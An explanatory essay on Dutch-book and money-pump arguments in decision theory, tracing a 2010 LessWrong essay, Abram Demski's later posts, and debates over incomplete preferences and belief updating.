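# Dutch-Book Arguments and Decision Theory: Jack's 2010 LessWrong Essay and Abram Demski's Later Work

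## The essay and its betting argument for probabilities

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person who takes it, that together lose money whatever happens. Since the 1920s, philosophers have used the threat of such losses to argue for probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident an agent is that a statement is true, such as 0.5 for heads on the toss of a fair coin or 1 for complete certainty. An agent is anyone or anything that holds beliefs and makes choices. Bayesians, who think of rational belief in this way, usually add a rule for changing beliefs called conditionalization. Under this rule, an agent that learns e should believe h exactly as strongly as it previously believed h given e. The axioms and the rule each have a Dutch-book argument.

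On 21 December 2010, a user called Jack posted *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction to Dutch-book arguments, on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning where the Bayesian view was close to orthodoxy. Jack found Bayesianism elegant but wanted a reason other than taste to accept it, and thought LessWrong had surprisingly little discussion of the most famous one. Abram Demski's posts on the subject came later, from 2017, when he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI.

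### Ten eggnogs

A unit bet on a statement pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. To link beliefs to prices, Jack supposes that an agent with degree of belief b in a statement will buy a unit bet on it for b dollars or less, and will sell one for b dollars or more. The seller takes the price now and owes the dollar if the statement turns out true. Jack calls this the will-to-wager assumption and immediately admits that it is problematic, but the example needs it.

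In the example, Jack sets out to drink ten eggnogs. Jack has a degree of belief of 0.30 in finishing them and 0.75 in passing out first. Exactly one of these will happen. A friend sells Jack two bets, each paying 1 dollar if its outcome happens, for 30 cents and 75 cents respectively. Jack has paid 1.05 dollars for bets that will return exactly 1 dollar in total.

| Outcome | Bet on finishing | Bet on passing out | Total |
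|---|---|---|---|
| Jack finishes | +0.70 | −0.75 | −0.05 |
| Jack passes out | −0.30 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The friend does not have to know anything about Jack's head for drink. The two numbers are enough.

If the two beliefs were instead 0.30 and 0.60, the friend would buy both bets from Jack, because selling them would give Jack a certain dollar for 90 cents. Jack would receive 30 cents for one bet and 60 cents for the other, then owe 1 dollar on whichever paid out, for a sure loss of 10 cents. When a reader asked about this case in the comments, Jack answered that the bookie buys the bets, and then reworded the will-to-wager assumption to make the selling side explicit. When two statements are exhaustive and exclusive, as here, the sure loss per dollar of stake is the difference between the sum of the beliefs and 1.

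### The theorem and its converse

The general result concerns three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out as follows:

- Non-negativity: no degree of belief is below 0.
- Normalization: a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", has degree of belief 1.
- Finite additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, the degree of belief in "A or B" is the degree of belief in A plus the degree of belief in B.

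Jack's first pair of beliefs cannot satisfy all of these rules. "Jack finishes or Jack does not" is a tautology, so its probability should be 1, but additivity would make it 1.05.

Q(A) is the price at which an agent will buy or sell a unit bet on A. By the Dutch book theorem, if these prices violate any of the probability axioms, a bookie can guarantee the agent a loss by choosing a set of bets at those prices and which of them the agent buys or sells.

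The proof for finite additivity is short. Let A and B be incompatible, and suppose that Q(A or B) is less than Q(A) + Q(B). The bookie sells the agent a bet on A and a bet on B, and buys from the agent a bet on "A or B". If A is true, the agent collects 1 on the first bet and pays 1 on the third. If B is true, the agent collects 1 on the second and again pays 1 on the third. If neither is true, nobody pays anything. The payouts cancel in every case, so only the prices matter, and the agent ends with

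Q(A or B) − Q(A) − Q(B),

which is negative. If Q(A or B) is greater than the sum, the bookie reverses all three trades. One of the essay's commenters supplied a case of this kind: belief 0.5 in A, 0.1 in "A and B", 0.2 in "A and not B". The agent pays 50 cents for a bet on A, takes 30 cents for bets on the two ways in which A could be true, and is down 20 cents for good.

A single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for an agent who violates any of the other axioms. An agent who prices a statement at −0.10 would pay someone 10 cents to take a ticket, and might then owe that person a dollar as well. An agent who prices a tautology at 0.90 will sell a guaranteed dollar for 90 cents, and one who prices it at 1.10 will buy a guaranteed dollar for $1.10.

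Jack only sketches this proof, and the sketch has a gap. He argues that any violation lets the beliefs over all possible outcomes add up to more or less than 1, which allows the eggnog trick or its reverse. But beliefs of 1.2 in a statement and −0.2 in its negation violate non-negativity and still add up to exactly 1. The essay's conclusion still holds, because an agent with these beliefs loses money by paying 1.20 for a bet that returns at most 1.

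A guaranteed loss from breaking the axioms would be a poor reason to obey them if agents who obeyed them could face one too. Alan Hájek has pressed this point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the converse theorem answers it. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny proved independently in 1955 that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to either side. A bet priced at the probability that it pays has an expected value (the average of its payoffs, weighted by probability) of zero. Expected values add, so any finite collection of such bets also has an expected value of zero. A collection that lost in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so there is always some case in which the agent at least breaks even.

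How much protection this gives depends on how normalization is worded and what counts as a sure loss. If only the tautologies of propositional logic must get probability 1, an agent can obey every axiom and still lose for certain by betting against "if b has property F, then something has property F", a logical truth that is not a propositional tautology. Extending the requirement to all logical truths still leaves out "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessary but not a truth of logic. Even an agent certain of every necessary truth can lose to a bookie who knows a contingent fact that the agent doubts. The usual remedy is to exclude losses that depend on contingent facts. That seems reasonable, since the argument was meant to expose a fault within the agent's own beliefs, not that the agent knows less than the bookie.

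Commenters on the essay also discussed how hard it is to find a Dutch book. For n basic statements there are 2^n combinations of true and false, and an agent who gave a non-negative degree of belief to each combination could check for consistency by seeing whether they sum to 1. But people have opinions about some compound statements and none about others. A commenter cited a result by Paris that deciding whether such an incomplete set of beliefs is consistent is NP-complete, a class of problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast general method. So the theorem guarantees that the losing bets exist, but not that an actual bookie could find them.

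The argument is older than the name "Dutch book". In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti identified degrees of belief with betting prices and called them coherent when no Dutch book was possible. Lehman's 1955 paper is an early source for the phrase, which he took from horse racing, according to *History of the Term Dutch Book*.

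Finite additivity covers "A or B" and, by repetition, any finite list. Philosophers still dispute whether a betting argument can also establish countable additivity, the same rule for infinite lists. Vann McGee constructed an infinite series of bets on a fair coin that are each favourable on their own but together guarantee a loss of 1 pound, even for an agent whose beliefs are countably additive. Richard Pettigrew concluded in 2020 that no betting argument for countable additivity could work. Lopez-Wild replies in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument does work if one admits only infinite sets of bets whose expected payoff is the limit of the expected payoffs of their finite parts. McGee's set fails this test because the expected payoff of its first n bets is n pounds, which grows without limit, while the whole set pays −1 pound.

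### Why Jack brings in decision theory

Jack does not think the theorem settles anything by itself. Jack calls it "a very dumb argument" if it is read literally as a warning about gambling, mainly because nobody has to take the bets. The essay's thesis is that a successful Dutch-book defence of Bayesianism cannot be separated from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values.

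Jack proposes replacing money with utility, a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and treating bets as unavoidable. Any decision under uncertainty resembles a bet (leaving the umbrella at home is a bet on dry weather), and an agent cannot avoid all decisions. So Jack imagines a bookie who takes no cut, settles bets in utility, and offers various sets of bets, of which the agent must choose exactly one. The agent has little control over which sets are offered, but often one will be clearly better than the rest. Jack expects that the further an agent's beliefs stray from the laws of probability, the more often it will choose badly. A proper argument would then present a class of decision problems that a non-Bayesian always answers suboptimally or inconsistently.

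The essay contains no such class. Jack mentions in a footnote having some more specific ideas, held back partly to see whether readers would reach the same ones, and qualifies the final statement of the thesis with "probably". The thesis is best read as a research proposal with some considerations in its favour. First, Jack reports that attempts to remove preference from the argument tend either to leave some of it in or to bring in machinery that already looks like probability. Second, the thesis suggests why belief should come in degrees at all. If every option but one were always worth nothing, an agent would have no use for fine shades of confidence. It needs them because outcomes can be better or worse by any amount. Finally, some LessWrong members went further and regarded probability as a mere by-product of choosing well. Jack observes that, for them, the ideal Dutch-book argument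 would not mention degrees of belief in its premises.

A commenter objected that it is circular to derive the laws of probability from a Dutch-book argument in units of utility. Such an argument takes utility as given, but the best-known argument for measuring value by utility, the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from preferences among gambles whose probabilities are given. Another reader pointed out that Leonard Savage had avoided this problem in the 1950s with a theorem that derives both probability and utility from preferences among acts, though it requires some very strong assumptions about events. Savage's theorem fits Jack's thesis well because it ties belief and preference together, but it is awkward for the essay because it doesn't use a Dutch book. Jack knew of work in this style by the philosopher Patrick Maher, but admitted in a footnote to not really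 understanding it.

Jack's essay has "decision theory" in its title but covers a narrow part of the field. Jack does not discuss money pumps, in which a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. The money-pump argument targets preferences rather than beliefs, and *History of the Term Dutch Book* traces it to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J.C.C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Jack also does not compare one decision theory with another. Jack comes closest in a footnote, worrying that some of the "novel decision theories" then circulating on LessWrong might have Dutch-book problems of their own, but does not say which theories or what bets. Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* later argued that an established theory has such a problem, namely causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would cause.

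### Reception

The essay has 30 points and 102 comments on LessWrong. A probability puzzle that another user had posted the evening before has more than twice as many points, at 67, but only slightly more comments, at 116. In a long stretch of the essay's thread, commenters argue about whether one can have a degree of belief strictly between 0 and 1 in an unproved mathematical conjecture. Jack acknowledged this problem but had not set out to address it.

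A list of links to the essay, stored in May 2024, contains only three posts and two comments, and one of the comments dates from the day the essay appeared. The 2011 post *(Subjective Bayesianism vs. Frequentism) VS. Formalism* mentions Dutch-book arguments once, in passing, as a source of intuition about belief and betting. Shovelain and Mckernon's *Aligning AI by Optimizing for Wisdom* (2023) uses the term once, in a parenthesis. Only the June 2017 post engages with the essay's substance. It uses Jack's name for the will-to-wager assumption and proposes a repair.

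On this evidence the essay did not frame the later debates at MIRI or on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on AI safety. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* has an address on that forum, but the forum opened years after the essay came out, so the address does not show who read it there. The lack of links to the essay does not rule out an unacknowledged influence, but Demski's account of his sources suggests other influences. In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* he tried to derive as much of decision theory as possible from Dutch-book and money-pump arguments, which is close to what Jack had asked readers to attempt. He wrote that he would not be too surprised if someone had done it all before, and the closest precedent he could name was a post by Stuart Armstrong on money pumps.

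## Whether betting losses reveal irrational beliefs or preferences

The Dutch book theorem is a piece of mathematics, and it needs a further premise on each side before it has anything to do with rationality. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, sets out the full argument roughly like this:

1. An agent's degree of belief in a statement fixes the price that it should pay for a bet on that statement.
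2. If these prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.
3. Beliefs that require an agent to accept a guaranteed loss are irrational.

Since the middle premise is the theorem, critics have attacked the step from belief to price and the step from loss to irrationality.

### From belief to price

In *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, Jack raised three objections to the will-to-wager assumption, one version of the idea that an agent's beliefs set the prices it will pay for bets. An agent that pays exactly its degree of belief for a bet expects to gain nothing, so it should decline if betting takes any time or trouble. Money also has diminishing value. A one-in-a-million chance of 100 million dollars is worth 100 dollars on average, but Jack would advise against paying that much, because 100 million dollars is probably not a million times as useful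 as 100. Finally, some people do not care about winning, and may enjoy betting at poor odds or prefer life without the money.

Jack answers all three objections by forcing the agent to choose among bets paid in utility. Utility measures whatever the agent cares about, so its value does not diminish and nobody is indifferent to it. Because the choice is forced, the agent cannot decline to bet.

However, a bet that an agent is forced to make may not reveal what it believes. One of the essay's commenters did not want to name a single price for each bet. The commenter would buy a bet on H for up to 30 cents and sell it for at least 70, and would buy a bet on not-H for up to 60 cents and sell it for at least 40. As written, these prices let a bookie make a sure 20 cents by selling the commenter the bet on not-H for 60 cents and buying it back for 40. But if we swap the two selling prices, no bookie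 can guarantee a profit, because every trade is then fair or better for anyone whose degree of belief in H is between 0.30 and 0.40. So an agent can avoid sure losses without having exact degrees of belief. If Jack's bookie forces this agent to take one side of a bet on H at 35 cents, the agent will pick a side, but the pick may not express any belief.

A better-informed bettor causes a different problem. Suppose you flip a fair coin and look at it while I cannot. My degree of belief in heads is still 0.5, but I shouldn't let you choose either side of an even bet. In June 2017 a LessWrong user proposed a repair called "bet or update": an agent offered a bet that looks profitable must either accept it or change its beliefs until the bet no longer looks profitable. This is sensible advice for real betting, but it is less useful for a Dutch book, which needs several bets priced from one fixed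 set of beliefs, because this agent may revise its beliefs after each offer. The classic argument avoids the problem by excluding better-informed bookies.

Brian Hedden's objection, which Pettigrew discusses, applies even to an agent who likes money and bets happily against an ignorant bookie. Hedden holds that agents should choose by expected utility even if their beliefs break the axioms. Take the eggnog bets, with beliefs of 0.30 in finishing and 0.75 in passing out. The 30-cent bet on finishing wins 70 cents or loses 30, so its expected value is

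0.30 × 0.70 − 0.75 × 0.30 = −0.015.

For the 75-cent bet on passing out, the same calculation gives −0.0375. Jack should therefore refuse both bets, which prevents the friend from starting the scheme.

Pettigrew replies that expected utility also gives strange advice to people with such beliefs. Dima and Esther both have a degree of belief of 0 that it will stay dry tomorrow, but Dima's degree of belief in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. Neither gives any weight to losing a bet on rain, so expected utility tells both to pay any price up to the full prize for such a bet. Yet it is surely reasonable for Dima to refuse a price that Esther accepts. Pettigrew suggests that agents with incoherent beliefs may follow either rule, and that beliefs are irrational if they merely permit a sure loss. This makes the step from belief to price easier to accept but, as Pettigrew admits, it requires a stronger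 step from loss to irrationality.

### From loss to irrationality

Alan Hájek observed that reversing every trade in a Dutch book turns a sure loss into a sure gain. By selling both eggnog bets instead of buying them, Jack would collect $1.05, pay out exactly $1 and gain 5 cents for certain. Agents who obey the axioms can never make a sure gain at their own prices. If the possible loss counts against Jack's beliefs, why doesn't the possible gain count in their favour?

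The reply is to consider all the bets an agent would accept, favourable ones as well as exactly fair ones. An agent whose probabilities obey the axioms can make a sure gain by buying a bet on heads and a bet on tails for 45 cents each. Any agent can therefore make a sure gain, but only agents who break the axioms will accept a sure loss.

This restores the argument's asymmetry, but it remains unclear why a loss that no real bookie will inflict should matter. Frank Ramsey and, later, Brian Skyrms thought that the loss reveals inconsistent preferences. Jack values the two eggnog bets at $1.05 as a pair of tickets, but at $1 when they are described as a guaranteed dollar. David Christensen objects in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) that the fault lies in the beliefs themselves. If agents with beliefs but no preferences thought P more likely than "P or Q", their beliefs would still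 be faulty, and it would be a strain to explain the fault by the inconsistent preferences they would have if they ever developed any.

Christensen takes the argument to reveal a defect in the beliefs themselves. A degree of belief of 2/3 "sanctions" a bet at 2:1 odds as fair, meaning that the agent should judge the bet fair, other things being equal, but need not want to take it. If someone can work out how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, without knowing any facts about the world, something is wrong with the odds. If one set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs too. Most of Jack's objections concern the willingness to bet, so they lose their force on this reading. Christensen regards the result as support from intuitions that people can have without knowing any probability theory, not as a conclusive proof.

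This diagnosis has a gap, because Jack could judge each eggnog bet fair on its own and still deny that the two are fair together. To rule this out, we must assume that bets keep their value when combined, which is close to the additivity the argument is meant to establish.

### Probability from utility, and utility from probability

Paying the bookie in utility exposes the argument to the charge of circularity that one of the essay's commenters raised. The details of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem make the charge more precise. An agent who chooses among lotteries, which give outcomes with stated probabilities, maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

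- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixtures of X and Z are better than Y and others are worse.

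The last two axioms make sense only if we already have probabilities to mix with. The commenter concluded that this theorem and the Dutch-book argument at least show that probability and utility are equivalent "in some sense". That is worth knowing, but it would not persuade someone who accepted neither probability nor utility.

Commenters recommended Savage's theorem, which assumes neither, and one by Anscombe and Aumann, which Jack thought begged the question because it derives subjective probabilities from physical ones. Another commenter suggested keeping the bets but making them in a "currency" found within the agent's own preferences. The agent must always prefer more of this currency, and whether a gamble in it is worth adding must not depend on which other gambles the agent already holds. An agent with such a currency has betting prices, and therefore probabilities, without a utility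 scale given in advance. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last can still have such a currency if each further unit of it stands for a larger sum of money.

### Demski's generalized Dutch book

Demski's *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017) bases its theory on a currency of this kind. The agent plays a game with a bookie and always holds a "prospect", made up of a proposition (such as "I have vanilla ice cream"), an amount of money and some contracts. A contract pays a fixed sum if a proposition turns out true. The bookie makes a series of offers, each of which lets the agent keep what it holds or swap it for something else. If the agent is indifferent, the bookie decides. Then the bookie tests propositions, and the contracts pay out.

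Demski defines losing through regret. If the agent ends with the proposition it started with, it regrets the game when it is no better off than if it had refused every trade, given the same test results. If trading has changed the proposition, this comparison no longer works, because some tests may have come out as they did only because of the trade. The agent then regrets the game only if its result is no better than any result it could have got by refusing. A generalized Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that makes the agent regret the game however it goes and leaves the agent strictly worse off in at least one case.

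This definition covers money pumps as well as bets. Suppose an agent prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, strawberry to chocolate, and vanilla to strawberry, and would pay at least 1 cent for each improvement. It starts with vanilla and pays 1 cent for chocolate, another for strawberry and a third to get vanilla back, so it ends with the same ice cream and 3 cents less. Demski's proof that preferences must be transitive needs only the last payment, so it also works if the agent is indifferent at the earlier steps.

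Demski defines the probability of A as the price that the agent puts on a contract paying 1 dollar if A is true. An agent immune to generalized Dutch books must obey the three axioms of probability and also give every possible proposition a probability above 0. Otherwise it would give away a contract on some possible A for nothing, and would lose a dollar if A came true without gaining anything if it did not. Its values must also follow a law of expected utility. If A and B cannot both be true, then

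V(A or B) × Pr(A or B) = V(A) × Pr(A) + V(B) × Pr(B).

For example, if A has probability 0.2 and value 10, and B has probability 0.3 and value 5, "A or B" must have value (2 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 7. Demski also proved a converse, that an agent whose choices fit such probabilities and values can extend its preferences to money and contracts without becoming vulnerable to generalized Dutch books. The resulting theory is a version of Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what one should expect on learning that the agent did it. The probabilities and values may include infinite and infinitely small numbers.

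These arguments rest on many assumptions about money, which *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* lists in full. They assume that more money is always better, that the agent would pay some small price to satisfy any strict preference, and that enough money outweighs any preference. They also assume that the agent values each contract independently of its other contracts and its money. The proof of additivity depends on this last assumption, because the bookie buys contracts on A and B from the agent as a pair, then sells them back one at a time for more. If the price of the second contract could depend on whether the agent already held the first, the profit could disappear.

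Demski defended the assumptions by proving that any preferences among propositions can be extended to imaginary money in a way that satisfies the assumptions, so the assumptions do not restrict what the agent can want to begin with. But he worried about how contrived the argument was, and whether slightly different definitions would lead to a different decision theory. In a comment, he described one change that would, from a paper on regret theory by John Quiggin in which the bookie must keep all earlier offers open. The money pump for transitivity then fails, and an agent can use different utility functions for different sets of options.

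Demski also assumes completeness, which means that any two options are comparable. He thought "a decent justification" for this was that his agent must always choose something. He knew of a money-pump argument for completeness but could not use it in his set-up.

### The complete class theorem

A year later, in *Complete Class* (2018), Demski no longer thought that such games could be the foundation. He wrote that "belief is not literally the same thing as willingness to bet", and that an agent who cares only about results has no reason to change its decisions because of what would happen in a thought experiment. He preferred to compare the options the agent actually has.

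Suppose there are two possible worlds, and an agent can choose a safe act worth 2 in both, an act worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, or an act worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither of the other acts beats the safe one in both worlds, but tossing a coin to decide between them is worth 5.5 on average in each world, so the agent should never choose the safe act. According to the complete class theorem, when the numbers of worlds and acts are finite, the policies that no alternative beats in this way are exactly those that maximize expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the worlds.

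This argument shows that the agent has a better option, without a bookie exploiting anyone. However, using the figure of 5.5 already assumes that a gamble is worth its average, which is part of what a foundation for expected utility should explain. Demski sketched a way to remove this assumption by making the coin part of the world, though the agent must still be able to rank its options within each world.

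### Agents that cannot compare two options

*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out a common argument for maximizing expected utility that combines von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with money pumps. According to this argument, an agent who doesn't maximize expected utility violates one of the theorem's four axioms, and an agent who violates an axiom is disposed to make choices that leave it worse off for certain. Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" linking failure to maximize expected utility with such choices as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems they cite and found that none establishes this link. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses, Dutch-book theorems constrain beliefs but not preferences,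 and the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley mainly argues against completeness. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete. Having to choose does not remove the gap, since you can pick arbitrarily. This is a direct objection to Demski's justification for completeness, and to any hope that Jack's forced choices would reveal exact degrees of belief.

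Such agents face a money pump. Suppose you start with the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Your preferences don't rule out either swap, but if you make both, you end up with the egg and one dollar less. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you consider worse than one you turned down earlier. Under this policy, once you have given up the egg, you keep the album. The policy never makes you act against a preference if you know in advance which trades are coming, can plan ahead and have transitive strict preferences.

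The philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects this escape. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he defends the money pumps with decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. In a reply to Thornley, he argued that once you hold the album, keeping the egg is no longer an option, and the fact that you could have kept it gives you no reason to refuse the egg minus a dollar. He added that the policy was not new and that he had already criticized it in his book as a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan because you made it.

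Much depends on this principle because, according to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson has argued that whether the transitivity pump works depends on whether someone torn between a career in law and one as a clarinettist has incomplete preferences or merely indeterminate ones. Demski had built the same principle into his game but had doubts about it. He wrote that an agent that must decide each round on the current offers alone cannot fully understand the game it is playing. That seems right, and if a rule forbids an agent to use what it remembers, its losses are partly due to that rule. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, likewise concludes from a puzzle about choosing between a diving holiday and a safari that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally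 over time.

Sami Petersen turned Thornley's idea into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under Petersen's rule, an agent considers the plans that are now acceptable and chooses any of them that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. An agent that follows this rule while planning ahead never ends up with an outcome it considers worse than another it could have had. Petersen extended this result to choices under uncertainty. The work had a practical aim, because Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist shutdown.

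Critics replied that an agent that protects itself in this way behaves as if it had complete preferences. One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* said that under the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the first step and from then on acts like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen answers by distinguishing what an agent does from what it was permitted to do. A mule that cannot compare hay with water will walk towards one of them, and we can predict from its direction where it will end up, but both were acceptable when it set off. The distinction may not matter much for predicting behaviour after the first step, but it matters a great deal for whether avoiding losses forces an agent to rank everything. On that question, Petersen's theorems support Thornley.

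Other critics defended completeness itself. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called Thornley's title plainly wrong and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. On the separate question of transitivity, Thornley later conceded that advanced AI systems may not know in advance which trades they will face, and that a money pump may work in that case.

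More recent work has not settled the question. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) found that arguments like the one about the extra dollar need not show any obstacle to rational choice. In April 2026 a LessWrong user offered a new theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*. It requires the agent to satisfy a stability condition in every scenario that its actions and outcomes allow. If the outcomes include "I don't climb the mountain and it is sunny", there must be a possible scenario in which climbing the mountain leads to that outcome for certain. The theorem therefore applies only when outcomes are defined in a way that avoids such contradictions.

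## Changing beliefs after evidence or calculation

The eggnog bets test the beliefs an agent holds at one time. Under conditionalization, an agent that learns e and nothing stronger should set its new belief in h equal to its old belief in h given e, which is the ratio P(h and e) / P(e). Jack uses a conditional bet to put a price on this ratio. A unit bet on h conditional on e works like an ordinary unit bet on h if e is true. If e is false, the seller calls off the bet and refunds the price.

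### The cider bets

In Jack's second drinking example, the company will choose either cider or eggnog, and Jack has a degree of belief of 0.5 in each. Jack's conditional degree of belief in finishing ten drinks if the company chooses cider is 0.9. But Jack does not conditionalize. Once the company has chosen cider, Jack's degree of belief in finishing will be only 0.7.

Before the company chooses, a friend sells Jack two bets. One costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if the company chooses cider. The other costs 90 cents and is a unit bet on finishing, conditional on cider. If the company chooses cider, the friend then pays Jack 70 cents for an ordinary unit bet on finishing.

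| Outcome | Bet on cider | Conditional bet | Later bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggnog | −0.10 | 0 | none | −0.10 |
| Cider, Jack finishes | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Cider, Jack does not finish | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.70 | −0.10 |

If the company chooses cider, Jack has bought a bet for 90 cents and sold the same bet for 70. The small bet on cider spreads that 20-cent loss over both choices of drink. In general, if c is the old belief in h given e and r is the lower belief that the agent will have after learning e, the sure loss per dollar of stake is

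(c − r) × P(e),

which here is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If r is higher than c, the bookie reverses every trade.

An agent that prices ordinary bets by its beliefs has no good reason to refuse conditional bets, because they can be built out of ordinary ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose Jack buys two tickets for 45 cents each. One is a unit bet on "cider, and I finish", and the other pays 90 cents if the choice is eggnog. Together they work as a 90-cent bet on finishing the cider that is refunded if there is no cider.

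*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts that David Lewis devised this argument and that Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. Philosophers call it a diachronic Dutch book because the bookie makes the bets at different times. Brian Skyrms later proved a converse, that an agent who conditionalizes is safe from such schemes.

### What the bookie has to know

Jack concluded that a bookie can exploit any update other than conditionalization. This conclusion is too strong. The friend had to choose a side of the first two bets before the company chose a drink, and that choice made money only because Jack's belief was going to fall. If his belief had risen to 0.95 instead, Jack would have sold the 90-cent bet for 95 cents, won 10 cents on the cider bet and finished 15 cents ahead.

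Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookie therefore needs to know in advance how the agent will depart from the rule. The bookie can't plan bets against an agent that follows no fixed rule and simply thinks again when the evidence arrives. If the agent has a definite probability of departing from the rule in a particular way, the bookie can sometimes protect the scheme with a side bet that wins if the agent does something else. But nothing in the argument requires an agent to have such a probability, so the argument counts only against planning to break the rule.

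The evidence must also be a statement that the agent learns for certain, from a known set of which exactly one member is true. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, even an agent who conditionalizes can face a sure loss. The Monty Hall problem is a simple example. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door A, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens B or C and reveals nothing behind it. The contestant learns either "not B" or "not C", which are both true if the prize is behind A. Conditionalizing on either raises the contestant's belief in A from 1/3 to 1/2, so a bookie can buy a bet on A from the contestant for 33 cents beforehand and sell it back for 50 cents, whichever door the host opens.

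The usual remedy is to conditionalize on "the host opened B" or "the host opened C", which cannot both be true. If the host picks at random when both doors are empty, the belief in A then stays at 1/3 and the profit disappears. Gallow attributes to Lewis the view that an ideally rational agent's evidence always has this form. That may be right for ideal agents, but it does not show that people whose evidence lacks this form must conditionalize on whatever they learn.

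David Christensen objected in 1991 that even a foreseeable change of belief need not be irrational. If one person will sell a bet on rain for 70 cents and another will buy it for 90, a bookie can make a guaranteed 20 cents by trading with both, yet neither person is irrational for disagreeing with the other. The same reasoning suggests that a disagreement between Jack before the choice of drink and Jack after it need not be irrational either.

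One answer is that Jack already has the plan when the friend makes the first offers. Jack values finishing given cider at 90 cents and, at the same time, intends to value it at 70 cents on learning that there is cider. This seems a fair reply about plans, but it doesn't apply to someone who changes their mind without having planned to. Even for plans, the conflict is milder than in the eggnog case, because Jack doesn't yet hold the 0.7 belief and only expects to.

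### Uncertain evidence and expected future beliefs

Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) starts from this gap in the argument. The post divides the orthodox view, which Richard Jeffrey called dogmatic probabilism, into five assumptions:

- An agent has different beliefs at different times.
- At any one time, its beliefs obey the axioms of probability.
- Only observations give it reasons to change them.
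- It becomes certain of whatever it observes.
- Observing e does not alter its beliefs conditional on e (rigidity).

Jeffrey's own view, radical probabilism, keeps the first two. Demski replaces the other three with a single requirement, that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent.

Without the assumption of certainty, an agent can learn from a glimpse. Suppose Jack sees the barrel in poor light and becomes 80% sure that it holds cider. Jack's belief in finishing is 0.9 given cider and, from the first example, 0.3 given eggnog. Jeffrey's rule weights the two by the new beliefs about the barrel:

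0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

up from 0.60 before the glimpse. This rule still assumes rigidity, and Brad Armendt found a Dutch book against agents who plan to follow a conflicting one. Jeffrey himself treated it as one permissible way to update.

Orthodox Bayesians may reply that Jack is certain of something, even if only that he had a particular visual experience. In a dialogue that Demski wrote for the post, Jeffrey answers that the retina and the brain process the signal at every stage, so there is no clear point at which Jack has "observed" it. One reader suggested conditionalizing on the fact that a message about the barrel had reached the system that does the updating. Demski answered that the agent would then need an explicit model of everything that could corrupt the message. That requirement may be reasonable for a machine with well-understood sensors. Demski concedes that he would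 not find Jeffrey's view very interesting if observation were the only source of new beliefs. It interests him because agents can also improve their beliefs by thinking for longer.

If the agent need not follow a rule, a single change of belief can be almost anything, except that a belief of 0 can never rise. The agent's expectations about its changes are more constrained. Suppose Jack's belief in X is 0.60 today, but the average of Jack's possible beliefs tomorrow, weighted by how likely Jack thinks each one is, is 0.50. A bookie pays Jack 50 cents for a certificate that will pay tomorrow's belief in X, in dollars, and sells Jack a unit bet on X for 60 cents. Tomorrow the bookie collects on the certificate and uses the money to buy back the bet. Jack loses 10 cents whichever way the belief moves. Present belief must therefore equal expected future belief. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026)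 likewise holds that coherence supports this requirement but does not compel a gambler to conditionalize without further assumptions.

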